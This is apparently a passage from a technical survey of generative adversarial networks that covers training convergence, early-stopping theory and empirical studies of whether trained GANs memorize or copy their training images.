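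With continuous-time gradient descent, θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the two parameters circle the equilibrium forever without reaching it. If θ is positive, the discriminator learns a slope that pushes it towards 0. That slope is steepest when θ reaches 0, so it pushes θ out on the other side. With finite steps, if the generator and discriminator update simultaneously, their parameters move further from the equilibrium at every step, whatever the learning rate. With the classic GAN loss and a learning rate of 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.125% per step near the equilibrium and doubles in roughly 550 steps. When the two take turns updating, Mescheder and colleagues observed stable cycles. With the common alternative loss for the generator, training does converge in continuous time, but extremely slowly.

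A penalty on the squared slope of the discriminator supplies the missing friction. If its strength is γ, then near the equilibrium θ obeys

θ″ + γθ′ + θ/4 = 0

which is the same kind of damped spring as in the simplified GAN. Mescheder and colleagues find that adding noise to the discriminator's inputs also gives local convergence. Wasserstein GANs need not converge with a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update, even with the usual penalty that steers the slope towards 1 instead of 0. The more recent paired loss changes nothing here, since Huang and colleagues show that on this example its gradients are identical to those of the classic loss.

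Earlier work had proved that GANs without penalties converge locally when the data and the generator have densities. A finite training set has no density, so that proof does not cover memorization. Mescheder and colleagues extend their own local convergence guarantee for GANs with slope penalties to data on lower-dimensional surfaces. A finite set of points is a surface of dimension zero, so if the other assumptions hold, a penalized GAN that comes close enough to memorizing its samples will converge to memorizing them exactly. Because the guarantee is local, it does not establish whether training gets that close.

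Oscillation can also lead to collapse. *A Mathematical Framework* gives an example in which the generator G(z) = az only stretches uniform noise and the target is uniform between 0 and 1. The discriminator is b|x|, with penalty cb²/2. The correct stretch is a = 1, and the error a − 1 follows the spring equation above with c in place of γ. If training starts at a = 2.5 and b = 0 without a penalty, a would swing as far below 1 as it started above, so it reaches 0 on the way, where every output is the same number. If c is above about 0.13, the penalty damps the swing enough to keep a from reaching 0, and a converges to 1.

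### Outputs that have to move

A network can shift probability only by moving its outputs, so researchers also study Wasserstein gradient flows. In these flows, every output moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and no network restricts it. Such a flow is an idealized generator that can adjust the output for each latent vector separately.

For some losses, such a flow certainly memorizes. According to Yang and E, if the loss is the squared W2 distance to P*(n), the model's distribution follows the shortest W2 path from its starting point to P*(n), so each output moves in a straight line to a training sample. However, GAN discriminators don't compute W2.

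MMD is closer to a GAN loss but harder to analyse. Rosenzweig, Slepčev and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein gradient flows of Maximum Mean Discrepancy with energy kernels*, study kernels based on −|x − y|^q with q between 0 and 2. In one dimension with q = 1, the loss is convex along the paths the outputs take, so the usual theory of convex flows gives convergence to any target, including a finite list of samples. The squared MMD falls at least as fast as 1/t.

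In two dimensions the convexity no longer holds, and the flow can stop before it reaches the samples. *Smoothed Distance Kernels for MMDs and Applications in Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2025) describes an arrangement with training samples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and model outputs at (0, 1/√3) and (0, −1/√3). Each output is equally far from both samples and from the other output. In an MMD flow, samples attract outputs and outputs repel each other. Here these forces cancel exactly for any kernel that depends only on distance, so the outputs stay where they are, away from the training samples.

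With the kernel −|x − y|, a slight turn of the pair of outputs lowers the loss, so this arrangement is a saddle point and a random start is unlikely to end there. In the same paper's numerical experiments, the flows typically approximated the target well. Rosenzweig and colleagues prove that a finite set of outputs approaches the set of stationary arrangements, and they construct saddle points to show that stationary arrangements need not be optimal.

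They also prove convergence to the target itself, assuming that the model and target have densities and that there are bounds on how far the probability spreads and how concentrated it becomes. A model that memorizes violates the bound on concentration because its density grows without limit at the samples. *The nonlocal attraction-repulsion transport equation with power kernels* (2026) describes an earlier convergence result that similarly requires a certain distance between model and target to stay bounded throughout training. The earlier work also proposed injecting noise to help the flow escape equilibria other than the target.

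Other convergence proofs also rely on a smooth target or on motion that a generator can't produce. *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge* (2022) uses the slope of the logarithm of the data density, which doesn't exist for a list of points. *A Jump-Modified Wasserstein Gradient Flow for Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Energy Kernels* (2026) proves convergence in MMD, but it lets probability jump, and its proof assumes a target with a density. *MiniMMD* (2026) gets near-global convergence for a large class of targets by moving the loss towards the χ²-divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. That divergence is infinite from any density to a finite list of points, so the method is unlikely to help with P*(n).

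*On the Convergence of Gradient Descent in GANs* (2020) is closer to practice because its generator has parameters. It shows that, with a suitably regularized discriminator, training is a gradient flow on half the squared MMD. The MMD to the training samples therefore never rises, but training can stop at a stationary point where the generator doesn't reproduce them. Such points exist even for simple generators. For example, if the training samples are −1 and 1 and the generator outputs only 0, the samples' effects on the gradient cancel. *A Mathematical Framework* proves that, for a smooth discriminator with the same symmetry, the gradient there is zero for every generator network that can output a constant 0.

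## How can a model come close to the true distribution before it memorizes?

Training on a finite sample starts out almost exactly like training on the true distribution P*, because the sample's random differences from P* have only a small effect on each step. If the model learns P* faster than these effects add up, there is a period when it is close to P* and has not yet memorized anything. Yang and E proved that such a period exists for their simplified GAN, which has no generator network, and had already proved it for the bias potential model. Both proofs assume that the model's network can represent P* easily.

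### Two runs from the same start

The proof compares two training runs of the simplified GAN that start from the same initial density p0. One run trains on the n samples and has density pn(t) at time t. The other trains on P* itself, which is impossible in practice, and has density p(t). Distance here is the root mean square difference between densities. The distance from pn(t) to the target density p* is at most the training error plus the generalization gap. The training error is the distance from p(t) to p*, which shrinks with time. The generalization gap is the distance from pn(t) to p(t), which grows with time.

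In the run on P*, each component of the error again decays as exp(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue under K. Components with small λ decay slowly, so the proof limits how much of the initial error they hold by using the norm ‖p* − p0‖_H. This norm is the smallest root mean square output weight with which a random-feature network can represent p* − p0. A component of initial size y adds y²/λ to the square of the norm. At time t it adds y²·exp(−2λt) to the squared error, which is y²/λ multiplied by λ·exp(−2λt). Since λ·exp(−2λt) is at most 1/(2et), summing over the components and taking the square root shows that the training error is at most 0.43·‖p* − p0‖_H/√t. Yang and E state the bound with a constant of 1.

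For the gap, subtract the training equation of one run from that of the other. The difference e = pn − p obeys

de/dt = K(P*(n) − P*) − K(e)

The last term never widens the gap between the two runs, because K has no negative eigenvalues. The first term is the difference between the gradients of the two losses, and it stays the same throughout training. The gap at time t is therefore at most t times the size of K(P*(n) − P*).

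### Why the two gradients are close

The size of K(P*(n) − P*) depends on how much the average activations of the discriminator's hidden units differ between the samples and P*. For one fixed unit, the average over n samples differs from the average under P* by about 1/√n. But there are infinitely many units, and some might fit the samples by accident.

Rademacher complexity measures how easily a class of functions F can do this. Give each sample xi a random sign ξi, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the class choose the function that best matches the signs:

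Rad(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n)(ξ1 f(x1) + … + ξn f(xn)) ]

If F contains every function with values between −1 and 1, some function matches all the signs, and the complexity is 1 however large n is. If F contains all functions with slope at most 1, and the samples are at least n^(-1/d) apart, some function matches all the signs with values of ±½n^(-1/d). With a million samples in 100 dimensions, the complexity is then at least 0.44. For random-feature functions of norm at most 1, the complexity is at most 2√(2 log 2d)/√n, which is 0.0065 for the same n and d.

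By a standard result, the largest difference between sample averages and true averages over a class is, in expectation, at most twice its Rademacher complexity. Adding a term for bad luck in the sampling, Yang and E find that with probability 1 − δ the two gradients differ by at most C/√n, where

C = 4√(2 log 2d) + √(2 log(2/δ))

With δ = 0.05, C is about 11 in five dimensions and about 24 for a 512 × 512 colour image, which has 786,432 dimensions.

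Arora and colleagues treated the same insensitivity as a weakness, because a discriminator that can't distinguish P* from a sample of it also can't detect missing diversity. Here it is an advantage, because a discriminator that barely distinguishes P* from the samples can push the model only slowly from P* towards the samples.

### When to stop

Together, the two parts bound the error by

‖p* − p0‖_H/√t + C·t/√n

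The table sets both constants to 1 and n to a million.

| Training time t | 1/√t | t/√n | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 63 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The bound is smallest at t = 63. In general, the minimum occurs at a time proportional to n^(1/3), where the bound is of order n^(-1/6). At this rate, halving the error takes 64 times as many samples in any dimension, while a memorizing model needs about 2^d times as many to halve its Wasserstein error. Early stopping therefore has the better rate only above six dimensions. In one or two dimensions, the training samples themselves approach P* faster than this bound shrinks.

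The stopping time doesn't have to be exact. At n = 10^6, the sum stays below 0.28 anywhere between t = 20 and t = 200. The range of suitable stopping times widens with more data. With a million samples, both terms are at or below 0.1 only at t = 100, but with ten billion they are at or below 0.1 anywhere from t = 100 to t = 10,000. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, show a similar pattern. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found that the time at which memorization begins grows in proportion to n, while the time needed to produce good samples stays constant.

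Yang and E state the result for W2, which they bound by the density difference times √d, the length of the cube's diagonal. This bound holds for W1 but can fail for W2, which squares distances before averaging them. For example, a distribution might spread half its probability evenly over the interval from 0 to 0.1 and the other half evenly over the interval from 0.9 to 1. Moving 1% of the probability from one interval to the other changes the density by only 0.045, but the W2 distance is at least 0.08. The W2 rate of n^(-1/6) holds if the target density stays above some positive level everywhere in the cube. For other targets, the corrected argument gives n^(-1/12), where the exponent is still independent of dimension.

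### Training both players together

When the discriminator and the density train at the same speed, with a penalty on the discriminator's values, the published bound on the gap grows as t^(3/2)/√n instead of t/√n. The best stopping time is then of order n^(1/4) and the error is of order n^(-1/8), so halving the error takes 256 times as many samples. Yang and E suggest that penalizing the discriminator's weights instead of its values may work better because it controls the discriminator's complexity more tightly.

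But the slower rate comes from a loose step in the proof. Each component of the gap behaves like a damped spring that starts from rest under a constant push q. Its displacement can't exceed 2q/λ, twice the equilibrium position, or qt²/2, the distance it would travel without the spring force or damping. Together, these limits bound the gap by C·t/√n, the same as before. Simultaneous training therefore also reaches n^(-1/6) at a time of order n^(1/3).

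Farnia and Ozdaglar even favour simultaneous training in *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (2020). They measure how much the trained model changes when one training sample is replaced. The size of this change limits the difference between the model's loss on the samples and its loss on P*. For losses that are nonconvex in the generator, their bounds are better for simultaneous updates at similar learning rates than for a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, and their GAN experiments support this. The difference in loss is not the distance to P*, since a low loss under a weak discriminator doesn't rule out copying. Still, neither analysis gives a good reason to avoid simultaneous training.

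### The bias potential model, with and without stopping

Because the bias potential model's loss is convex in its potential V, training on P* for time t brings the KL divergence to at most ‖V* − V0‖²/(2t), where V* is the target's potential and V0 the initial one. The potentials of the two runs separate by at most C·t/√n, as in the GAN, which adds at most 2C·t/√n to the divergence. Yang and E conclude that stopping at a time of order n^(1/4) gives a KL divergence of order n^(-1/4). This exponent isn't directly comparable with the GAN's, because KL behaves like a squared distance. A KL divergence of order n^(-1/4) guarantees a total variation distance of at most order n^(-1/8).

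Limiting the norm of V gives a better guarantee and needs no stopping time. Suppose training minimizes the loss on the samples over all potentials of norm at most R, where R is at least ‖V*‖. For these potentials, the loss on the samples and the loss on P* differ by at most CR/√n. The trained potential's loss on the samples is no higher than that of V*, so its loss on P* exceeds that of V* by at most 2CR/√n. The KL divergence is therefore at most of order n^(-1/2). The model can train until it converges without memorizing, because memorization requires the norm of V to go to infinity.

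For a five-dimensional target with ‖V*‖ = 50 and δ = 0.05, the norm bound guarantees a KL divergence below 1 with about 1.3 million samples. Early stopping needs about 13 billion for the same guarantee. These are upper bounds, so the real difference may be much smaller. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) shows that early stopping in least-squares regression acts much like a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

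The right norm bound R depends on the target's norm ‖V*‖, which nobody knows in advance. If R is too small, the model can't represent the target, and if R is too large, the guarantee weakens in proportion. *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* avoids choosing R by adding a penalty of λ‖V‖/√n to the loss. The penalty strength λ has to be at least C, which depends only on the dimension and the confidence level, so λ can be set without knowing ‖V*‖. The KL divergence is then at most 2λ‖V*‖/√n.

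### Losses that lead straight to the samples

Early stopping helps only if the model passes near P* on its way to the samples. When an unrestricted model trains on the squared W2 distance to P*(n), it follows the shortest path in W2, and Yang and E argue that the closest point on this path is generally about as far from P* as P*(n) is. Their argument uses the curvature of the space of distributions under W2, which keeps each point on the path at least as far from P* as it would be in a flat triangle with the same side lengths. If the initial model is at distance 1 from both P* and P*(n), and these two are 0.5 apart, no point on the path is closer to P* than 0.484. Stopping early then reduces the distance to P* by at most about 3% compared with full memorization. A lucky starting point could lead to a path that passes closer to P*, so the argument does not cover every run.

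Minimizing W1 should cause similar trouble, and some GANs explicitly try to do this by training a discriminator with slope at most 1. Yang and E show that a random-feature discriminator learns the optimal such function very slowly. They consider a model that already equals P*, the uniform distribution on the cube. The best discriminator with slope at most 1 would separate this model from the training samples by about n^(-1/d), and would start driving the model towards the samples. A random-feature discriminator with norm r can separate P* from the samples by at most about r·C/√n, so it needs a norm of at least order n^(1/2 − 1/d) to achieve the same separation. Gradient ascent on a bounded objective increases the norm more slowly than √t, where t is training time, so learning the optimal discriminator takes longer than order n^(1−2/d).

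With a million samples in 100 dimensions, n^(1−2/d) is about 760,000. In this simplified setting, a GAN meant to minimize W1 generalizes partly because it fails to compute W1. But the proof covers only discriminators with fixed hidden units, and one whose hidden units are also trained may learn to pick out the samples much sooner.

### What the experiments found

Yang and E tested the early-stopping theory on the bias potential model, not on a GAN. They trained networks with 500 fixed hidden units on 25, 50, 100 or 200 samples in one to five dimensions, and repeated each setting 20 times with new samples. In every run they recorded the lowest KL divergence from the target and when it occurred, then fitted both quantities as powers of the number of samples, n.

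| Dimension | Exponent of the lowest error | Exponent of the best stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.74 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −0.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 4 | −0.74 | 0.26 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.31 |

The error fell quickly, reached a minimum and then rose slowly as the model began to memorize. The best stopping time grew roughly as n^0.3, where n is the number of samples, close to the predicted n^(1/4). The lowest error fell much faster than the guaranteed n^(-1/4). From 25 to 200 samples, it fell by a factor of about five, while the guaranteed bound falls by a factor of less than two. Yang and E note that the error seemed to fall exponentially before the minimum, and that a proof of this would improve the bound to n^(-1/2)·log n.

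The exponents show no sign of getting worse with dimension, but five dimensions is a weak test. Yang and E could not go higher because they computed the KL divergence on a grid, after random sampling proved too noisy. The target was also easy. They gave every hidden unit the same output weight of 50, which makes the density a single bump in the middle of the cube, built from the same kind of units as the model. The theorem's constants are too large for its bound to be informative here. For 200 samples in five dimensions, it limits the KL divergence to about 89, but even the untrained model's divergence is at most 50.

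A fall followed by a rise also doesn't prove memorization. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) analyses another energy-based model, trained with samples from a Markov chain. When the chain moves too slowly, the KL divergence almost reaches its best value and then rises again. When the chain moves fast enough, early stopping has no benefit. Memorization probably does explain the rise in Yang and E's case, given what happened in their long one-dimensional run.

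### Targets the network can't represent easily

The rates hold only if ‖p* − p0‖_H or ‖V*‖ is finite, and are useful only if that norm is moderate. Yang and E call the condition weak because densities that satisfy it can approximate any other density arbitrarily well. For a target outside the function space, the rate depends on how fast the approximation improves as the norm grows. If functions of norm R come within R^(-β) of the target, the GAN's density error is of order n^(-β/(6β+4)). The order is n^(-1/10) for β = 1, but n^(-1/406) for β = 0.01. If β shrinks as the dimension grows, the rate again suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

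The dependence on dimension can also return through the norm. Since no eigenvalue of K exceeds 1, ‖p* − p0‖_H is at least the root mean square difference between p* and p0. Suppose p0 is uniform and the target uses only half the range of each of 100 coordinates. The target then occupies a fraction 2^(-100) of the cube, and the norm is at least about 2^50, or 10^15. The required number of samples grows as the fourth power of the norm, to more than 10^60. So the number of samples can grow exponentially with dimension, even though the exponent doesn't depend on it. Real images occupy a tiny part of pixel space, so this is a serious problem for any attempt to explain image GANs with the theorem.

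The bias potential model handles concentrated targets better because it represents the logarithm of the density. For the same target, the lower bound on ‖V*‖ is only about 35. But *On Energy-Based Models with Overparametrized Shallow Neural Networks* (Domingo-Enrich, Bietti and colleagues, 2021) shows that simple potentials can be hard for it too. The paper proves a similar guarantee for norm-bounded training, of order n^(-1/2) plus an approximation error, and compares networks with fixed hidden units to networks with both layers trained. The targets had potentials made of one, two or four neurons, in 10 and 15 dimensions. Networks with both layers trained learned these targets well, while those with fixed hidden units learned them poorly. A single ReLU neuron lies outside the fixed-unit function space, and approximating it there requires a norm that grows exponentially with dimension.

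For networks that learn their hidden units, the same work gives a rate that does not depend on the full dimension of the data. If the potential is a sum of functions that each depend on only k directions in the data, the KL divergence falls as n^(-1/(k+3)). Whether photographs have this structure is an open question, and the guarantee applies to a norm-bounded optimum, not to early stopping.

Using finite networks is a smaller problem. If the discriminator has m hidden units, the simplified GAN's error bound gains a term of order √(t/m). Keeping this term as small as the other two at the best stopping time requires m to be of order n^(2/3), or about 10,000 units for a million samples.

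### Adding a generator

For a GAN with a generator, the gradients of the loss on P* and the loss on the samples still differ by only about 1/√n. Yang and E therefore expect the gap between a run trained on P* and a run trained on the samples to grow as t/√n here too, but they present this as a heuristic. In the simplified GAN, the term −K(e) pulls the two runs together, but a generator's loss is nonconvex, so small differences between the runs can grow.

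If differences grow at rate κ, the gap can reach (exp(κt) − 1)/(κ√n) instead of t/√n. With a million samples, t = 63 and κ = 0.1, that is 5.4 instead of 0.063. Real training need not be this unstable, but the proof does not rule it out. The other half of the argument, that training on P* itself converges to P*, is also unproved for ordinary GANs.

### Finding the stopping time

You can't tell from the training loss when to stop. In the simplified GAN with an optimal discriminator, the loss keeps falling even after the model passes its closest point to P* and moves towards the samples. The formula for the stopping time depends on the unknown target through the term ‖p* − p0‖_H. In their experiments, Yang and E found the best stopping time by comparing the model with a target they had built.

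For regression, the stopping time can be estimated. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* derives an estimate and conditions under which stopping early helps. Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026) estimate the time from Rademacher complexity, without any training, in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*. Both analyses are for linear models that fit functions, so they don't carry over directly to a GAN.

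Held-out data can show when to stop training the bias potential model. Apart from a constant, the model's KL divergence from the target is the average of V over P* plus log Z, and fresh samples give a good estimate of that average. A GAN has no density to evaluate, so its natural held-out score is the discriminator's loss, which in the simplified GAN is half the squared MMD. But a model that has fully memorized the training set is still within about 1/√n of P* in MMD, so this score can stay low long after the best time to stop.

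## Do trained image GANs copy their training data?

When a GAN trains on a few hundred or a thousand images, most of its outputs can be copies of those images. Researchers have found much less copying with tens of thousands of images or more. At that scale, the usual failures are outputs that lack variety and training that breaks down.

### Duplicates that are not copies

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested whether real GANs produce as few distinct images as the theory of limited discriminators allows. Their test relies on the birthday paradox: in a group of only 23 people, two probably share a birthday. A batch of s images contains s(s − 1)/2 pairs. If the generator draws evenly from N distinct images, each pair matches with probability 1/N, so the chance of at least one match is about

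1 − exp(−s²/(2N))

The probability of a duplicate reaches one half when s is about 1.18√N, so duplicates in half of all batches of size s suggest about 0.72·s² distinct images. Arora and Zhang round this up to s².

A GAN's outputs vary continuously and never match exactly, so the test looks for near-duplicates. Software picks the 20 most similar pairs in a batch, and a person decides whether any are duplicates. Arora and Zhang trained a DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. At least half of its batches of 400 faces contained a duplicate, which suggests that it can produce at most 160,000 distinct faces. ALI, a GAN that also learns to map images back to latent vectors, needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates that often, which suggests about a million distinct faces.

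If a model had memorized all 200,000 photographs, half of its batches of about 530 images would contain duplicates. The batch size at which duplicates appear therefore can't by itself distinguish the DCGAN from a memorizing model. Arora and Zhang also compared the duplicates with the nearest training photographs and concluded that the GAN was not just memorizing its training set. This result is evidence of mode collapse without data-copying, and evidence against the memorization limit, where every duplicate would be a training image.

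Variety was even lower on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. A Stacked GAN, one of the best models for this dataset at the time, produced duplicates in half of its batches of only 50 automobiles or 50 frogs. That suggests it could produce at most 2,500 distinct images in each of these classes, half the 5,000 in the training set. For aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, duplicates were this frequent only in batches of 500. Here too, the closest training images looked quite different from the duplicates.

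The estimate of N assumes that all images are about equally likely. A generator that gave one image a probability of 10% and spread the rest over billions of others would still produce duplicates in about 61% of batches of 20. Arora and Zhang accept this because such unevenness would itself be a failure. The human judgement is a bigger worry, because the inspector has to tell duplicates from different photographs of the same person. CelebA shows about 11,000 people, so a batch of 400 real photographs would contain roughly seven pairs of the same person.

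In a rougher experiment, Arora and Zhang varied the width of the DCGAN's discriminator. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, as the small-support theorem suggests.

### Searching the latent space for training images

A generator may be able to produce copies that don't appear in a modest batch of samples. Webster, Rabin and colleagues searched for such copies directly in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019). For a given photograph, they adjusted the latent vector to make the generator's output match the photograph as closely as possible, pixel by pixel. A generator that has memorized its training photographs should reproduce them more accurately than photographs it did not train on.

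They trained three GANs on 26,000 celebrity faces. For comparison, they used GLO, a generator without a discriminator, which learns to reproduce each training image from a latent vector fixed in advance. The gap in the table is the difference between the two median errors, divided by the held-out error.

| Generator | Training images | Median error, training | Median error, held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
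| DCGAN | 26,000 | 0.0495 | 0.0504 | 1.8% |
| GAN with slope penalty | 26,000 | 0.0340 | 0.0343 | 0.7% |
| Progressive GAN | 26,000 | 0.0331 | 0.0339 | 2.2% |
| GLO | 128 | 0.0010 | 0.0330 | 97% |
| GLO | 1,024 | 0.0020 | 0.0081 | 76% |
| GLO | 8,192 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | 18% |
| GLO | 26,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0044 | 3.7% |

A statistical test found no significant difference between training and held-out errors for any of the three GANs. At the memorization limit, training photographs would be as easy to recover as the generator's own outputs. The DCGAN was far from that limit, with a median error of 0.0037 on its own outputs, about one-thirteenth of its median error on training photographs.

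The evidence against occasional copying is weaker. If a GAN had memorized 1% of its training photographs, or 260 faces, the median would hardly change. GLO trained on 26,000 images also passed the test, so the GANs may have passed because the dataset was large rather than because of anything specific to adversarial training. Webster and colleagues could not check this because they were unable to train a good GAN on a few hundred images.

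### Copying on small datasets

Feng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *When do GANs replicate?*, trained GANs on small sets of images and found that many of the GANs copied their training images. They used BigGAN and StyleGAN2, two of the strongest image GANs of the time, with their original training procedures. Each training set was a random subset of one of three datasets, with 200 to 8,000 celebrity faces, 1,000 to 8,189 flowers, or 200 to 30,000 bedrooms. They drew 1,024 images from each trained GAN and counted an image as a copy if its pixel distance to the nearest training image was below a threshold. This standard is strict, since it can miss a copy that is shifted slightly.

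The share of copies was high on the smallest sets and fell as the sets grew. In the study's supplement, *When does GAN replicate?* (2021), 89.75% of BigGAN's outputs and 63.08% of StyleGAN2's counted as copies on a set of 1,000 flowers. These shares would be lower under the stricter threshold used for the main results.

Feng and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of each training set and found that the share of copies falls exponentially as this dimension rises. They also describe the fall with dataset size as exponential, but the formula they fit is a power law, which falls much more slowly. Each doubling of the flower set adds about 2.7 to the estimated dimension, so each doubling reduces the share of copies by a constant factor. The curves for different datasets had similar shapes, so the result on one small subset was enough to predict the rest of a curve, with a median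 error of 4.6 percentage points.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, both GANs produced copies even when they trained on the full dataset. MNIST's estimated intrinsic dimension is only 12.7, about the same as that of 200 celebrity faces. But MNIST has 60,000 training digits, and a newly written seven might also fall within the threshold of one. Without knowing how often held-out digits do, it's hard to say how many of the matches are due to data-copying.

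The study is more relevant to data-copying than to the full memorization limit, because it measured how close the outputs were to the training set, not how much of the training set they covered. A GAN that produced only ten of its 1,000 training images of flowers would score 100%. This would combine copying with mode collapse, as do the traps that Sun and colleagues found in the classic GAN loss.

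### The discriminator memorizes

A generator gets information about the training images only through the discriminator, so it can copy only what the discriminator passes on. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018), which introduced BigGAN, found that the discriminator memorizes its training images. The discriminator was trained on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and correctly classified more than 98% of them as real, but only 50–55% of held-out photographs, which is no better than guessing. The discriminator for 128 × 128 pixel images has 88 million parameters, or about 70 per training image.

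The generator that Brock and colleagues trained did not seem to have memorized anything. They looked up the nearest training images for some of its outputs, both by pixels and by the features of two image classifiers, and the matches were visibly different pictures. The generator also produced convincing intermediate images between quite different outputs. Checks like these can rule out wholesale copying but can easily miss rare copies.

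Training eventually collapsed, with image quality falling from its best to its worst within a few hundred iterations, so Brock and colleagues used versions of the model saved shortly before the collapse. This early stopping was meant to avoid the collapse, and it does not guarantee that the model was saved before any copying began.

They suggest that memorization makes the discriminator unstable. Once the discriminator classifies every real image confidently, real images stop contributing to its gradient. Generated images then push its outputs steadily down until it misclassifies many real images and abruptly corrects itself. But a smaller discriminator, which should memorize less, made the results worse, and so did dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. A strong enough penalty on the discriminator's slope prevented the collapse but considerably reduced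 image quality.

More data did help keep training stable, for hundreds of thousands of iterations on 292 million photographs from another dataset. The forum post *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?* points out that Brock and colleagues don't report whether the discriminator trained on those photographs also did better on held-out images.

### Memorizing or breaking down on little data

In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of the face dataset FFHQ. They measured quality with FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better models. FID improved similarly at first for every subset, then began to rise, and the rise came sooner with less data. With fewer than 30,000 faces, the images were generally poor and lacked variety.

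At the same time, the discriminator became increasingly confident, and its outputs for held-out faces became more like those for generated faces. The gradients it passed to the generator came to depend on only a few features, so the generator could produce nonsensical images. This resembles the flat gradients that Arjovsky and Bottou derived for a perfect discriminator. A discriminator that has memorized the training images therefore doesn't necessarily lead the generator to reproduce them.

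Karras and colleagues also calculated the FID of a hypothetical model that replays its training images. With 1,000 faces, their improved training method only matched this score, and StyleGAN2 without the improvement did worse. It had therefore broken down before memorizing the whole set, although it may have copied some of the images.

*Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) reports a similar pattern on points drawn from a mixture of three Gaussians in 1,024 dimensions. GANs trained on fewer points performed worse, and their outputs lay farther from the training set. The outputs of even a perfect model would lie farther from a smaller training set, but those of a memorizing model would not.

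These results seem to contradict those of Feng and colleagues, who found the most copying on the smallest sets. But their image ratings suggest that a GAN can copy its training data and also produce poor images. They asked nine people to rate each of 100 images from every trained GAN. In three of the six combinations of GAN and dataset, the ratings were high on the smallest sets, where the GAN copied, lower on medium sets and high again on large ones. But StyleGAN2's images of flowers and celebrity faces were poor on the smallest sets and improved as the sets grew. With 1,000 flowers, it produced many near-copies and poor images in the same run.

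The difference between the studies may come from how varied the images were, their resolution or how long training ran. None of the studies tracked both copying and breakdown over a training run, so it is still unclear which comes first.

### Repairing the discriminator doesn't stop copying

Karras and colleagues proposed distorting every image, real or generated, before it reaches the discriminator. The distortions include flips, rotations and colour changes, each applied with probability p. Training raises p when the discriminator assigns positive scores to more than about 80% of the training images and lowers it when the share is smaller. As long as p stays below about 0.8, the generator still learns to produce undistorted images.

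With this method, training no longer broke down on any of the face subsets. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) also reports that the method removes overfitting on small datasets, but this refers to overfitting by the discriminator. A generator that gets a useful signal for longer also has more time to learn individual images.

In *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection*, Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) found evidence that image GANs copy their training data. They trained three GANs on CIFAR-10 and used the features of an image classifier to measure how far each output was from its nearest training image. For comparison, they measured the same distance for CIFAR10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected by repeating the CIFAR-10 procedure. BigGAN's outputs were closer to the training images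 than the new test images were, which is data-copying as Meehan and colleagues define it. BigGAN with distorted images had the best FID of the three GANs and also copied the most.

Part of this gap may come from the choice of test set. CIFAR10.1 excludes near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images, so its images lie farther from the training set than random new images would, and even a perfect model would seem to copy a little. Against the original CIFAR-10 test set, which overlaps heavily with the training set, the GANs appeared to copy less. The ranking of the three GANs is more reliable because all three were scored against the same test images.

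### Rejecting near-copies during training

Bai, Hsieh and colleagues argue that early stopping can't solve this, because a GAN learns some parts of the data faster than others. On CIFAR-10, the GAN learned manufactured objects with clear outlines, such as cars and ships, more easily than birds or frogs, and it also copied the easier classes more. A single stopping time can therefore come after the GAN has started copying cars but before it has learned frogs well. The usual practice of stopping when FID starts to rise doesn't prevent copying either, since Meehan and colleagues had already found copying in leading GANs. Yang and E's early-stopping theorems don't answer the objection about uneven learning, because they bound a distance over the whole distribution and don't guarantee that the GAN fits every part of it best at the same time.

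Their alternative is memorization rejection. Before each generator update, the generator produces an image, and the training program measures its distance to the nearest training image. If the distance is below a threshold, the program discards the image and draws another. The discriminator still trains on all generated images, and no images are discarded after training. In effect, training stops early for outputs that are already close to a training image and continues for the rest. Rejection keeps training from pulling those outputs closer to the training set, but doesn't push them away from it.

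The method relies on the observation that, below a certain distance from the training set, closer images don't look better. When Bai, Hsieh and colleagues sorted BigGAN's pictures of horses by distance to the training set, the closest fifth all looked equally good, although some were much closer than others. Raising the threshold to 0.13 reduced copying without making FID worse. Higher thresholds reduced copying further but lowered quality, and a little copying remained at 0.16. For comparison, the average distance from a training image to the nearest other training image is 0.15.

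Copying fell most in the classes where it had been worst, and the other classes hardly changed. The improvement also appeared in distances measured with other classifiers, so it was not just an artifact of the classifier used in training. The distance checks roughly doubled the training time.

### Copies recovered from trained models

Rare copies matter for privacy even when the average output is original. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) searched for them directly. For each of three GAN designs, the researchers trained 256 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, and they found training images among ten million generated pictures. They also searched a million outputs from each of several publicly available models and recovered training images from both GANs and a diffusion model. Overall, they found that diffusion models leak more of their training data than GANs do.

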